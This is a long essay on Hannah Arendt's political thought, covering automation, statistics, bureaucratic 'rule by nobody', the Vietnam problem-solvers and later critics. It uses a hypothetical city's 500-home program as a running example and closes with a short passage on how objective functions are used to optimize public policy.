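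The French philosopher Jacques Derrida saw a problem with the "we" in the Declaration of Independence, because the signers spoke for an independent people that came into being only through the signing. In a 1991 article comparing Arendt and Derrida, the political theorist Bonnie Honig argued that no founding can avoid appealing to something it has not yet established. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Arendt on the Declaration of Independence* (2013), Honig also thinks Arendt says too little about the hidden things people must have in common to make promises at all. The signers shared a language, a legal tradition and a view of whose promises counted, which excluded slaves, whose contracts the law did not recognize.

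Honig argued that if no founding fully justifies itself, later citizens have good reason to challenge and amend it, much as the Romans, in Arendt's account, augmented theirs. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, did this in 1852 when he told a white audience that the Fourth of July was "yours, not mine" and then used the Declaration's principles to argue against slavery.

### The councils

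Arendt's main criticism of the founders was that they left ordinary citizens few places to continue acting. The Constitution gave no role to the town meetings where many colonists had learned politics. Representatives could debate and decide, while other citizens voted occasionally. Jefferson saw the danger late in life and proposed dividing the counties into wards small enough for every citizen to take part.

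Arendt believed that people create such places themselves when they get the chance. In a passage reproduced by For Work / Against Work, she recalls how Russian factory workers formed councils, or soviets, during a wave of strikes and again in February 1917. German soldiers and workers did the same in 1918, and no party had designed any of these councils. She imagined a republic in which local councils would send delegates to higher ones, so that authority would come from below at every level.

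The historical evidence is less encouraging than Arendt suggests. The Bolsheviks kept the name of the soviets but took away their independence. In Berlin, some councils wanted to make the council system the basis of the new German constitution. A national congress of the councils rejected this by a large majority in December 1918 and called parliamentary elections. Many of the people she admired for acting together evidently wanted a parliament.

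Membership is another problem. Arendt expected the councils to consist of people who cared enough about public affairs to come forward, and she accepted that this could mean the end of general suffrage as we know it. She thought those who stayed away would have excluded themselves. But a parent with two jobs may stay away for lack of time, and without a vote would have to live by promises other people made.

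## Arendt on automation, administration and government by problem-solvers

Arendt did not expect automation to solve the problem of the parent with two jobs, although it might seem that everyone would have evenings free for a council meeting if machines did most of the world's labor. When she wrote about machines, statistics and expert advisers between 1958 and 1971, she seldom described rulers as craftsmen with a plan. She more often saw danger in a process that nobody steers toward a finished product, or in an administration in which nobody answers for what it does.

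### Laborers without labor

In the prologue to *The Human Condition*, Arendt predicted that automation would probably empty the factories within a few decades. People had always wished for freedom from labor, which a privileged few had enjoyed. She thought the wish was coming true at the wrong moment, as wishes do in fairy tales. In her view, people, even presidents and prime ministers, had come to treat nearly everything they did as a way to earn a living, and they no longer knew what they would want freedom for. She called this "a society of laborers without labor" and wrote that surely nothing could be worse, though labor that damages workers' health arguably is.

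Automation did not empty the factories as soon as Arendt expected. American manufacturers employed more people in 1979 than in 1958. But she also thought automation was changing what making is, and that part of her argument does not depend on when the factories empty.

Arendt took much of her picture of the automated factory from *Automation* (1952), by the management consultant John Diebold. He described how manufacturing had changed from a series of separate steps into one continuous process, in which machines would eventually also take over monitoring and control. Manufacturers would then design products that machines could make efficiently, whereas a carpenter picks tools to suit the design. A product would still do its basic job, but the machine would largely determine its shape. Arendt called this "the exact reversal" of means and ends, and doubted that the distinction still made sense.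 She concluded that the categories of *homo faber* no longer applied.

That goes too far. A welding robot in a car plant follows a drawing more exactly than any carpenter could, and somebody still decides which car to build. But what Arendt noticed also happens in offices. A welfare agency may offer families whatever its forms can record, whether or not they need it. Its staff have no model of the good society in mind and let the procedure determine what counts as help.

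### Leisure and vacant time

In 1964 Arendt spoke in New York at the first Conference on the Cybercultural Revolution. Her talk, "On the Human Condition", appeared in the proceedings, Hilton's *The evolving society* (1966). The conference was about cybernation. In the same volume, *The Negro and Cybernation*, by the Detroit autoworker James Boggs (1966), defines cybernation as automation in which computing machines, instead of people, operate the "nerve centers".

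Arendt worried about the time automation would free, though she did not oppose automation as such. She distinguished leisure, when people are free from the needs of life and can attend to the world they share, from vacant time, which is left over after labor and sleep and which people fill with entertainment. She had been harsher in 1958, when she wrote, in a passage reproduced by For Work / Against Work, that the laborer's spare time is "never spent in anything but consumption" and that more of it only makes his appetites greedier. If so, automation could keep citizens out of politics without anyone planning it, and no ruler would have to tell them to mind their private business, as Peisistratus told the Athenians.

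The Russian factory workers Arendt admired for forming councils show that "never" is wrong. Boggs expected nearly the opposite of what Arendt feared. Employers had long given Black workers the jobs that white workers refused, and those jobs were now disappearing. He argued that people with no place left in production would have to fight in politics for a share of what the machines produced. Engineers could say whether new equipment would replace most of General Motors' workers, but what should happen to those workers was a political question.

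Boggs and Hilton had both signed the Ad Hoc Committee's *The Triple Revolution* (1964), a memorandum to President Johnson that called for a guaranteed income. Such an income would make it easier for people who struggle to pay rent to attend a council, though it would not give them a reason to attend.

### Behavior in large numbers

Arendt thought modern governments had turned housekeeping, which the Greeks left to each family, into the main public business. She called the result society, a kind of enormous family that expects its members to behave, meaning to follow the usual pattern, and discourages them from acting. In her view, economics, whose chief tool was statistics, could become a science only once most people followed such patterns.

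Statistics works best with large numbers. Suppose each household in a city pays its rent late one month in ten, independently of the others. Among *n* households, the share who pay late in a given month typically differs from 10 percent by about √(0.1 × 0.9 / *n*), which is three percentage points for 100 households and 0.03 points for a million. Arendt's political conclusion from this kind of regularity was that, as a population grows, its members conform more and become "less likely to tolerate non-behavior".

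Her conclusion does not follow, because the arithmetic concerns averages, and a million households may have a million different reasons for paying late. The forecast also depends on households deciding independently. If the tenants agree on a rent strike, it fails however many of them there are. People can therefore upset the forecast by acting together, which fits Arendt's theory of action better than it fits her worry about the size of the population.

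The bus company in Montgomery, Alabama, could have made good forecasts of its ridership until December 5, 1955, when most of its Black passengers began a boycott that lasted more than a year. In a long table of American bus journeys, the boycott is a small fluctuation. Arendt objected to applying statistics to history because the rare deeds that show what a period meant appear only as deviations. Her objection is a good reason not to rely on such a table to understand the 1950s, though passenger counts are still useful for other purposes.

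She also feared that officials would come to like uniformity, which she called the "no longer secret political ideal" of a society absorbed in routine. An official who enforces a statistical norm computes the average of what people already do, rather than starting with a model as a craftsman does, and then treats those who depart from that average as a problem. Often this is harmless, as when a school measures how well most eight-year-olds read and gives extra lessons to those who lag behind. It becomes what Arendt feared when officials treat opinions the same way.

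### Rule by nobody

If a whole society has one interest, its members have nothing to argue about and need only good administrators. Arendt called the assumption of a single interest the "communistic fiction", a term she borrowed from the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who later signed the 1964 memorandum. Myrdal attributed the assumption to liberal economists rather than to socialists. He objected that economists who speak of society's interest treat society as a single person, although what happens in it results from many people's intentions.

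Arendt used this idea to explain bureaucracy. The head of a household once represented the family's single interest, and an absolute king did the same for a nation. Once everyone took the common interest for granted, the king became unnecessary, and offices could govern without him. She called the result rule by nobody and warned that it might, in some circumstances, be one of the cruelest and most tyrannical kinds of rule.

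In *On Violence*, Arendt called rule by nobody the most tyrannical government of all, because no one is left who can be asked to answer for what is happening. Someone who loses her housing benefit, for example, may be told by the clerk that he only applied the rule, then learn that the author of the rule's formula has retired and that the minister does not comment on individual cases. Plato's expert was an identifiable person whom citizens could have blamed. Arendt thought this lack of accountability helped to explain the unrest of the 1960s, since people who have no one to argue with are more tempted to turn to violence.

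Her account leaves out the benefits of rules. A clerk who must apply the same formula to everyone cannot favor his relatives. Many bureaucracies also let people appeal to a tribunal, where an official has to give reasons. Rule by nobody does not excuse the people who carry it out. When Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, described himself in court as a small cog, Arendt replied that a court tries persons and not cogs. Officials in a bureaucracy escape responsibility only while no one has the right, or the courage, to question them individually.

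### Reckoning and thinking

Arendt thought computers showed that Thomas Hobbes had been wrong to regard reasoning as the reckoning of consequences and to rank it so high, since machines could already reckon better than people. Some of her contemporaries thought instead that computers might soon think.

Arendt's remark that a computer could not foretell the outcome of action depends on her view that a deed's meaning emerges from the story that follows. In March 1955, nine months before Rosa Parks's arrest, the Montgomery police arrested a fifteen-year-old, Claudette Colvin, for refusing to give up her bus seat, but no boycott followed. A machine that correctly predicted both refusals would still not have shown which one would begin a movement, because that depended on what thousands of other people did next.

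A better machine might have predicted that too, and Arendt did not prove this impossible. Even if the machine could not interpret the events, that would hardly comfort citizens whose government could forecast everything they did.

Behaviorists, such as the psychologist B. F. Skinner, explained conduct by the rewards and punishments that follow it. At the end of the book, Arendt wrote that the trouble with their theories is "not that they are wrong but that they could become true", because people might become easier to predict.

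She did not spell out how this could happen, but a workplace provides an example. A manager believes that workers care only about pay per item, so he pays by the item, forbids conversation and dismisses anyone who suggests improvements. After a year, the remaining workers do care only about pay per item, and he regards his theory as confirmed. He somewhat resembles a craftsman because he has arranged the conditions. In Arendt's version, people give up their individuality and settle into "a dazed, 'tranquilized,' functional type of behavior" without anyone needing to arrange the conditions.

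This was premature as a forecast. Two years later, four Black students sat down at a lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and began a wave of sit-ins across the South. Arendt had allowed for such action, writing that people had not lost their capacities and were not about to lose them.

### Acting into nature

Arendt thought that philosophers had treated politics as making without managing to abolish action, and that people had instead turned their capacity to act toward nature. She offered little evidence that the two developments were connected, but her description of the second does not depend on a connection.

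Craftsmen take material from nature, and early scientists observed it. Later scientists used experiments to set conditions and provoke processes. Eventually they started processes that would never have occurred on earth without them, such as the release of nuclear energy. Arendt called this acting into nature because, as with action among people, nobody can be sure where it will lead. She cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who had told an interviewer that he was doing basic research whenever he did not know what he was doing.

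Nobody can recall radioactive fallout the way a maker can break up a failed product. Arendt thought the remedies for action did not help much either, because forgiving works only between people. She found it ironic that scientists, whom the public considered unpolitical, were almost the only people left who knew how to act together, as they had done since founding their learned societies in the seventeenth century. But she thought their action could not reveal who they were or give rise to stories, because it took place outside the web of human relationships.

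Promises have turned out to be more useful here than Arendt expected. From the 1930s, manufacturers used chemicals called CFCs as a safe coolant in refrigerators, but in the 1970s chemists discovered that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and the layer is slowly recovering. The treaty stopped people from adding to the damage, though it did not undo the damage already done. Arendt's warning applies more strictly to processes that continue on their own after people stop, such as the spread of a new organism.

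### Advisers who could not test their theories

In the prologue, Arendt also gives a reason to distrust the political judgment of scientists as scientists. She writes that they "move in a world where speech has lost its power" because much of what they know exists only as mathematics, and citizens cannot debate what nobody can put into words.

The advisers Arendt criticized in *On Violence* used the language of science without its discipline. She wrote that few things were more frightening than the growing prestige of "scientifically minded brain trusters" in government. Defense intellectuals such as Herman Kahn prided themselves on thinking about the unthinkable, meaning nuclear war. Arendt replied that they did not think. She argued that they worked out the consequences of situations they had assumed, and after a few paragraphs treated their assumptions as facts from which they derived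 others.

Nobody could check a theory of nuclear war the way a carpenter checks a measurement, by seeing within the hour whether the joint fits. Arendt also argued that forecasts only extend processes already under way, so they hold as long as nobody acts and nothing unexpected happens.

Kahn could have answered that governments with nuclear weapons have to consider how a war might begin, and that refusing to calculate does not make war less likely. Arendt had no reply to this. Her complaint is stronger against advisers who could have checked their assumptions but did not.

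### The problem-solvers in Vietnam

In June 1971, *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Robert McNamara had commissioned it while he was Secretary of Defense, and 36 people had compiled its 47 volumes. One of them, Daniel Ellsberg, leaked it. Arendt's essay on the papers, "Lying in Politics", appeared in *The New York Review of Books* that November.

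Arendt was interested in the men the journalist Neil Sheehan had called "problem-solvers". They had come into government from universities and think tanks, some trained in game theory or systems analysis, which compares the costs and effects of different ways to reach a goal. They were intelligent and confident, and they loved theories. Arendt thought they wanted to get rid of contingency, the fact that human affairs could always have gone differently. They liked to present three options, two of them extreme, which made the third look sensible.

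The problem-solvers also expressed aims and prospects as numbers. In 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, assigned percentages to the American aims in Vietnam: 70 percent for avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 for keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands, and 10 for giving its people a better and freer life. Arendt found his honesty refreshing. Another document gave odds of 70 to 30 that the Saigon government would reform rather than leave the Americans where the French had been in 1954.

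Arendt objected that no one can decide what to do from such odds alone. Even if the chance of avoiding a general war were 80 percent, it would not follow that a government may take the risk. A decision theorist would agree, because the expected loss is the probability of the disaster multiplied by its size, and the odds give only the probability. Arendt also argued that the size of that disaster is incalculable. An analyst can still assign it a number, but this makes the calculation look more complete than it is.

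American officials kept changing their goals in Vietnam, so unlike a carpenter, they could not have said when their work was done. They first justified bombing North Vietnam as a way to prevent the collapse of the government in Saigon. That government collapsed before the raids began, so they said that the bombing would make the North call off the rebels in the South. Later they wanted to convince the enemy that he could not win, then to avoid humiliation, and finally to avoid admitting defeat. Arendt concluded that "the goal was the image itself", meaning the reputation of the United States as the greatest power in the world.

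### Reports that nobody used

The government's own intelligence services had described the war quite accurately. In 1961 they estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the roughly 17,000 Vietcong, the Communist rebels in the South, were local recruits. But officials continued to speak of a conspiracy directed from abroad. In 1964 President Johnson asked whether the rest of Southeast Asia would fall if Laos and South Vietnam did, as the domino theory predicted. The Central Intelligence Agency answered that probably no other country would quickly follow, except perhaps Cambodia.

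Walt Rostow, one of Johnson's advisers, gave the clearest example of treating an assumption as a fact. The war correspondent Bernard Fall had suggested that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, might disown the war in the South if bombers threatened his new factories. Rostow turned this suggestion into the statement that Ho "has an industrial complex to protect". North Vietnam had too little industry for the threat to work.

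Reports from the field were less reliable than the intelligence estimates, because superiors judged officers by progress reports that the officers wrote themselves. Ellsberg described an American commander whose adviser insisted on reporting that the Vietcong still held certain hamlets. The commander told the adviser that he was writing the Americans' own report card, and asked, "Why are you failing us?"

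The United States began sustained bombing in 1965 and had more than half a million troops in Vietnam by 1968. In a memo from which Arendt took her epigraph, McNamara described his country as killing or seriously injuring a thousand noncombatants a week. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam took Saigon in 1975. More than 58,000 Americans had died, and probably well over a million Vietnamese. Laos and Cambodia also came under Communist rule that year, but Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia did not, so the agency's estimate was good.

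### Was Arendt fair to the analysts?

Arendt wrote that one sometimes has the impression that a computer, rather than human decision makers, "had been let loose in Southeast Asia". The image is memorable but misleading. McNaughton used his figure of 70 percent to say that reputation mattered most, and nobody had calculated it, by computer or otherwise. Arendt's best evidence against the officials is also a number, the estimate that 80 to 90 percent of the rebels were local.

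Some of the most quantitative people in the Pentagon were skeptics. Arendt reported in The New York Review of Books that the government decided to bomb the North against the advice of McNamara's systems analysts. In 1966 a group of leading scientists told McNamara that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war. The following year Alain Enthoven, head of the Pentagon's systems analysis office, pointed out that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore limit his own losses, however many troops the United States sent. These analysts used calculation to contradict a theory, which Arendt said the problem-solvers failed to do.

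Toward the end of the essay, Arendt conceded that the problem-solvers' methods were not at the root of the disaster. The older cold warriors had prepared the way with their belief in a single worldwide Communist conspiracy, and she thought the problem-solvers were remarkably free of such ideology. She also praised the integrity of those who wrote the history. But these concessions are easy to miss after so many pages about men who "did not judge, they calculated".

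Her evidence was also limited. She said in a note that she worked from the one-volume paperback that *The New York Times* had put together. And she may have exaggerated how far the officials had lost touch with reality. None of the presidents wanted to be the first to lose a war, especially before an election. A president who understood the intelligence reports might still have preferred a stalemate to a defeat. That would be a serious failing, but too much faith in mathematics would not be the cause.

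Arendt's remaining criticism concerns which question the analysts answered. Systems analysis can show that bombing is a poor way to break an enemy's will, but somebody else has to ask whether the United States should be trying to break it. Under the Constitution, that question belonged partly to Congress. Arendt noted that the Johnson administration briefed foreign governments on its plans to bomb North Vietnam but apparently did not consult the leaders of Congress.

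Ordinary citizens could have joined the discussion without secret files. Apart from the intelligence estimates, Arendt found little in the Pentagon Papers that a regular newspaper reader did not already know, and no argument for or against the war that people had not debated in public for years.

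## Can politics do without goals and experts? The debate since 1972

In November 1972, Arendt answered questions at a Toronto conference on her work. The novelist Mary McCarthy, one of her closest friends, asked what citizens should do in public once they have a constitution. If economics, welfare and school busing do not belong in politics, McCarthy said, "I am left with war and speeches". She added that the speeches have to be about something.

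Arendt admitted she had asked herself the same question. She first answered that what people need to discuss in public changes over time. Then she proposed a test. If someone can figure out the right measure with certainty, administrators should take care of it, and a public debate about it would be "phony and a plague". Citizens need to meet to discuss what nobody can figure out this way. She thought a town meeting, for example, might decide better than officials where to put a bridge.

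The philosopher Albrecht Wellmer asked Arendt to name one social problem that was not also political. She chose housing and said that every such question has "a double face". She did not think anyone should debate whether people ought to have decent housing, but whether that housing should be racially integrated was a political question. The architect George Baird then mentioned that the British government had classified many houses as inadequate although their residents disagreed. Arendt welcomed the example. If people love their neighborhood and don't want to leave it even for an extra bathroom, she said, they should settle the matter publicly. But she thought experts could figure out how many square feet a person needs for a decent life.

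McCarthy (1984) recalled in Partisan Review that when she asked this question at a panel on Arendt's work, Arendt agreed that only war, diplomacy and oratory would be left for politics and did not seem concerned. The Toronto transcript, which Melvyn Hill published in 1979, contains a much better answer. McCarthy also remembered Arendt arguing that a hot breakfast would solve all the problems of New York's schools, because hungry children cannot learn. McCarthy pointed out that a politician who campaigned for the breakfasts would have strayed outside politics as Arendt defined it. By the test Arendt gave in Toronto, however, the breakfasts also have two sides. A nutritionist can say what the children should eat, but whether the city or their parents should pay for it is open to argument.

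### A city with money for 500 homes

Suppose a city has money to build 500 homes. Its planning department wants to demolish a district of damp old houses by the river and move the residents to new apartments on the outskirts, where land is cheap. Some council members would rather repair the old houses and build the new ones in richer neighborhoods, where homeowners object.

By Arendt's test, an engineer should find out why the walls are damp and what it would cost to dry them, while citizens should decide whether to break up the neighborhood. This division is sensible, but it differs from the view many readers attribute to her, because the same program is partly a matter for administrators and partly one for citizens.

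Two of her own examples fail the test, though. The first is how much space a decent life requires, which nobody can calculate. Doctors can find out how crowding spreads tuberculosis, but people also disagree about whether a teenager needs a room with a door. The second is that everyone should have decent housing, which is a moral conviction and not something anyone figured out. Arendt may have meant that a civilized society should treat it as settled, but many voters do not, and in a city where they are the majority, somebody has to argue for it.

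Arendt had also moved the line between social and political questions. In "Reflections on Little Rock" (1959), she criticized the federal government for forcing Southern schools to integrate, partly because she thought this interfered with parents' right to choose their children's company. She considered that a social matter, in which people may discriminate. In 1972, she used integration in housing as her example of a political question. Housing and schools differ somewhat, but her change of emphasis suggests that the boundary depends a good deal on who draws it and when.

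### The social question

Arendt's reluctance to treat poverty as a political matter came from her study of the French Revolution. In *On Revolution* she blamed the Revolution's failure on mass poverty, which was known in the nineteenth century as "the social question". Howl at Pluto's *Worldly objects, the welfare state, and 'authentic' politics* (2016) reproduces the central passage, in which she says the urgent needs of the people "unleashed the terror and sent the Revolution to its doom". She argued that hungry people could not wait for political deliberation, and that leaders who pitied them lost patience with persuasion and compromise and grew angry at anyone who stood in the way. Arendt concluded that trying to end poverty by political means is futile and dangerous, and she hoped technology would end it instead.

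Arendt was right that people who need bread tonight are in a poor position to deliberate. But by the summer of 1793, France was at war with most of its neighbors and fighting a civil war in the west, and these wars explain at least as much of the Terror as hunger does. The Parisian crowds also made a specific demand, a legal maximum price for bread. The deputies could discuss this like any other proposal, and they did so before adopting it.

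Arendt wrote that the hidden wish of the poor was "To each according to his desires", and that people who live for their desires will never be free. Martin Jay (1978), a historian of ideas, objected that this makes endless desire sound like a result of poverty, when the rich have had it too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the more general criticism that Arendt's comparison between the economy and a household hides economic power. If the city treats its 500 homes as a matter of housekeeping, it may overlook the landlord who owns half the river district and will make a fortune when the city buys it for demolition. Residents might learn about him only if people argue about housing in public.

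### Bargains and silences

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had already learned a great deal from Arendt when he published his essay on her concept of power in 1977. Max Weber had defined power as one person's chance of getting his way against resistance. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013), Habermas thought Arendt had usefully drawn attention to where power comes from rather than how people use it. He agreed with her that it comes from people talking to one another and reaching an understanding.

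But Habermas objected that politics also includes strategic action, in which people calculate how to get others to do what they want. Arendt tended to group this with violence because it treats other people as means. A council member who wants the 500 homes might promise to support a colleague's stadium if he votes for the homes. She hasn't forced or deceived him, but she also hasn't persuaded him that the homes are a good idea. Many councils would pass very little without such bargains. Habermas concluded that Arendt's idea of politics was too narrow, one "that is not applicable to modern relationships".

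In *Arendt and Heidegger* (1996), Dana Villa replies that Arendt was not trying to describe everything people call politics. In his view, her concept of action is useful to critics because it is so different from what politicians usually do. This protects her ideal, but it also means that anyone who wants to understand how a city council works will need other concepts.

Habermas's own essay contains a better defense. He acknowledged that politicians compete for power that already exists and cannot produce it by competing. The council member can trade her vote because people elected her and because the city accepts what the council decides. If residents stopped accepting its decisions, her vote would be useless to the man with the stadium. Arendt was therefore right about the source of power, even if she said too little about what happens to it afterwards.

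Habermas also pointed out that an agreement can be suspect even if nobody was threatened. The families by the river may never ask for homes near the good schools because nobody they know has ever lived there. He called such obstacles structural violence, and they are hard to identify with Arendt's theory. But someone then has to say what the families would want if they saw their situation clearly, a role a little like that of Plato's expert. Habermas tried to avoid giving anyone that role by describing fair conditions for a discussion and leaving its outcome to the participants.

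In an earlier review of *On Revolution*, which Jay quotes, Habermas argued that a right to political freedom means little to people who depend on others for their livelihood. A tenant who expects to be evicted if she criticizes her landlord at a hearing has such a right only on paper. Habermas added that Arendt had good reason to insist that welfare is not the same as freedom from domination.

### Politics for its own sake

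Jay accused Arendt of wanting *politique pour la politique*, politics for politics' sake. He read her as saying that politics must not be a means to anything else, including public welfare and social justice. He compared her with the German "decisionists" of the 1920s, who cared more about acting resolutely than about what the action was for. One of them was Alfred Baeumler, later a leading Nazi philosopher, who described action as "setting off in a direction" without first knowing what one favors.

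Jay needed good evidence to compare Arendt, a refugee from the Nazis, with Baeumler. He relied heavily on a sentence from "What Is Freedom?", an essay in *Between Past and Future*, in which Arendt says that free action must be free from its motive and its intended goal. But he left out what she went on to say, that motives and aims are important in every act and that "action is free to the extent that it is able to transcend them".

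Leon Botstein (1978), a former student of Arendt's, replied to Jay in the same issue of Partisan Review. He argued that identifying action with freedom, as Arendt did, implies that action needs ends, and he attributed this to her reading of Kant. This defense is risky because she had criticized Kant for speaking of human beings as ends.

James Knauer stayed closer to Arendt's text in a 1980 article for the *American Political Science Review*. He argued that she allowed political action to have goals and even to use strategy, and denied only that reaching the goal gives the action its meaning. She located that meaning in what she called a principle, such as honor or the love of equality, which inspires people as they act and is visible in how they do it.

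If the council votes to spread the 500 homes across every neighborhood, it has an obvious goal. If the builder then goes bankrupt after 200 homes, the council has missed its goal, and 300 families have every right to be angry, but the vote still showed that the city regarded them as equals who could live anywhere in it. A different council might build all 500 behind a railway line so that nobody else had to see them. It would reach its goal but insult the people it housed, and someone who only counted homes would still prefer it to the first council.

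Knauer answers the charge that Arendt had no place for goals, but not Jay's question about how anyone can tell which deeds are glorious without a standard from outside politics. Arendt's examples of principles include fear and hatred as well as honor and equality. The council that built behind the railway line was also acting on a principle. To explain why it acted badly, we need to say it was unfair to the tenants, and Arendt's theory of action does not supply that judgment.

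Jay also noted that Arendt considered indifference to usefulness one of the most sinister features of totalitarian rule. He thought a politics that ignores consequences could lead to the same fantasies. As a remedy, he proposed only that people can express something through politics and also try to get something done, which Arendt, as Knauer reads her, could accept.

### What do citizens talk about?

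Hanna Pitkin's 1981 essay on justice centered on the problem of fairness. Like Arendt, Pitkin believed that taking part in public life can be rewarding in itself, which may be why Arendt's citizens exasperated her so much. She wondered what they discuss "in the endless palaver of the agora", and wrote that they resemble "posturing little boys clamoring for attention". Arendt borrowed a great deal from Aristotle but left out justice, which he considered central to politics.

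Pitkin distinguished two meanings of "public". It can mean that anyone can see a thing, or that the thing affects a great many people. The council's hearing on the 500 homes is public in the first sense, even if nobody comes. If three people at a bank decide in a closed office to stop lending in the river district, their decision is public in the second sense. Arendt wrote mostly about the first. Some of the worst injustices happen when decisions that affect many people stay hidden, and citizens have to force them into the open.

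According to Pitkin, people usually enter politics because they need or want something for themselves. There they meet others who also want things, so they have to turn "I want" into "I am entitled to", a phrase she borrowed from the philosopher Joseph Tussman. A mother who wants one of the new apartments might say that families with young children should come first. She has now proposed a rule, and an elderly couple can ask why age should count for less than children. If she is honest, she may find that her case is weaker than theirs. She came to the meeting to meet a private need, but now has a reason to think as a citizen because she has to argue about justice.

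Pitkin's argument is a strong answer to Arendt's worry about the poor because it lets them bring their needs into politics. It also explains how action differs from lobbying, since a lobbyist can get what the client wants without accepting a rule that might go against the client. But Pitkin assumes that people in need have time to give reasons. They usually do with housing programs, most of which take years. They don't in a famine, and Arendt's warning still has some force there.

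### Contest or cooperation

Seyla Benhabib thought that readers were arguing about two different ideas of action that Arendt had never separated. In *The Reluctant Modernism of Hannah Arendt* (1996), she distinguished agonal action, in which people compete before their peers to show how outstanding they are, from narrative action, in which people reveal themselves by taking part in a shared story. Agonal action needs a public space and a small group of near equals, like the assembly in Athens, while narrative action can happen wherever people act together. One of Benhabib's examples is a private dining room where dissidents meet.

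A council member who makes a brilliant speech against the demolition is acting in the first sense. The residents who met in a kitchen a month earlier and decided to refuse to move were acting in the second, although nobody outside the street had heard of them. Benhabib prefers the second idea and concludes from it that a discussion is public because of how people conduct it, so nobody can rule out housing or wages as topics in advance. A dispute over whether something belongs on the public agenda is often itself a struggle for justice.

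Villa distrusts readings of this kind because he thinks that people who keep only the parts of Arendt they find useful end up domesticating her. He defends the strict version, in which political talk is about politics. George Kateb, another of her interpreters, compared this kind of talk to a game, which "is not 'about' anything outside itself". Villa admits that the comparison leaves out the seriousness of politics.

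He finds a better answer in the examples Arendt admired, including the debates over the American Constitution, the workers' councils and the civil rights movement. In each case people were trying to create or preserve a public realm in which they could go on acting together. That gives her citizens something to discuss besides war. They could discuss whether a city can remain one political community if its rich and poor never live near each other, but bathrooms would not be included.

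Villa's criterion is less strict than it looks. A family that keeps moving between relatives' homes may have no address at which to register to vote and no evenings free for meetings. Housing them helps preserve the public realm, and much the same is true of schools and wages. Villa reports that Richard Bernstein had asked how Arendt could insist that everyone must have the opportunity to participate while ignoring what people need to participate. Villa eventually writes that what citizens debate matters less than whether they keep a participatory spirit and a commitment to their common world. By then his view of what politics can be about is fairly close to Benhabib's, though he still values political contest more than she does.

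### What the finished homes do for politics

So far the 500 homes have appeared only as something the city argues about and then builds. Patchen Markell argued in a 2011 essay on the structure of *The Human Condition* that Arendt's three activities are not separate domains. Lewicki (2025), in *Art As The Parasitic Process of Thought*, quotes Markell's description of work as "the fraught conjunction of two different pairs of concepts". Work produces laborers' tools, but also the monuments and books that preserve people's deeds. A strict separation between making and politics would therefore have to divide work itself.

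Lewicki points out that art fits Arendt's account of fabrication badly. Jackson Pollock did not paint from a model, and nobody can make a second painting the way they can make a second walking cane. Lewicki concludes that Arendt should have treated art as a different process. But she may instead have described fabrication too rigidly. An architect often changes a drawing after visiting the site, and may change it again after future tenants ask for kitchens that face the courtyard so they can watch their children. The homes are still products of work, even though the model was not fixed beforehand and the people affected helped shape it.

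Bonnie Honig, whose work on founding also starts from Arendt, made a related argument in *Public Things* (2017). She drew on the psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott, who thought that a small child learns to deal with reality partly through an object, such as a blanket, that survives the child's love and rage. Honig argued that citizens similarly need parks, schools and libraries that they own together, become attached to and fight over. If the city sold its 500 homes to private buyers, the homes would still provide shelter, but the residents would have less reason to meet. Public things can also divide people. In the 1950s and 1960s, some American cities closed their public swimming pools so that Black and white residents would not share them.

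Steven Klein (2014), in *Fit to Enter the World*, applies a similar idea to the welfare state. He argues that Arendt feared the loss of the institutions through which people can see economic matters as common concerns, and that she did not want to purify politics of those matters. A pension, for example, gives its recipient both money to live on and a recognized place in society. Klein takes his title from a phrase in Arendt's discussion of works of art, which is a weak basis for a theory of pensions, and he grants that her view of the welfare state was equivocal.

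His historical evidence is more persuasive than his quotation. In the 1880s, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck set up social insurance funds, hoping to win workers away from the socialists. Howl at Pluto recounts that the socialists demanded that workers help run the funds. One activist said that workers could become "the most knowledgeable interpreters of their own wishes and demands". Bismarck had treated workers as material to be shaped, but they used the funds to begin something he did not want.

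Something similar could happen in the city even if the planners get their way. Suppose they demolish the river district and move everyone to the outskirts, into new buildings with one boiler room, one laundry and one set of broken elevators. After a winter of complaints, the tenants elect a committee and demand control of the repair budget. The city was wrong to fabricate the buildings without them, but this did not prevent them from acting.

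### Who decides what experts can decide?

Arendt can defend a distinction between two ways of handling a question, but not separate lists of political and social subjects, because housing alone would have to be on both. The city can treat a question as technical when the people concerned agree on what would count as a good answer and someone with training can find it. For example, they want roofs that don't leak, and a roofer knows which materials will last. A question is political when people disagree about what a good answer would be, or when those who have to live with the answer want to change it.

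On this version, politics can have both goals and experts. The residents and the planners both have goals, and an engineer who thinks the old houses are beyond repair should come to the hearing and say so. The residents may ask for a second opinion. But the engineer may not treat their wish to stay as another defect of the site. Doing so turns the planning of houses into what Arendt objected to, the fabrication of a community out of people who had no part in designing it.

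A serious difficulty with her Toronto test is that somebody has to decide whether a question is technical, and no expert can figure that out with certainty. If the planners decide, they can remove almost anything from debate by finding a number for it. A minimum floor area, for instance, may sound like a fact about how much air people need, but enforcing it can get a whole street condemned. So citizens have to be able to reopen any question, even one that everyone once considered technical.

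They can't examine every pipe. In practice a city will leave most decisions to its staff until somebody objects, so a great deal depends on how hard it is to object. A resident of the river district has a better chance if she can read the plan without hiring a surveyor and if the hearing is held outside her working hours.

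## How AI is used to optimize public policy

A city that wants a computer to choose a policy has to express its aims as a number. Programmers call the rule for calculating this number an objective function, and an optimizing system searches for the policy that makes the number highest. A social welfare function is an objective function that scores outcomes for a whole society, for example by adding up everyone's income.

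Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering the center. Officials choose a score, such as the hours residents save in traffic minus a penalty for every household that can no longer afford to drive to work. Programmers then build a model of the drivers, which estimates how many will pay, take the bus or set off earlier at each price. A search program tries thousands of combinations of prices, streets and times in the model, keeps those that score well and varies them. The city introduces the best combination, measures what drivers actually do, corrects the model and searches again.

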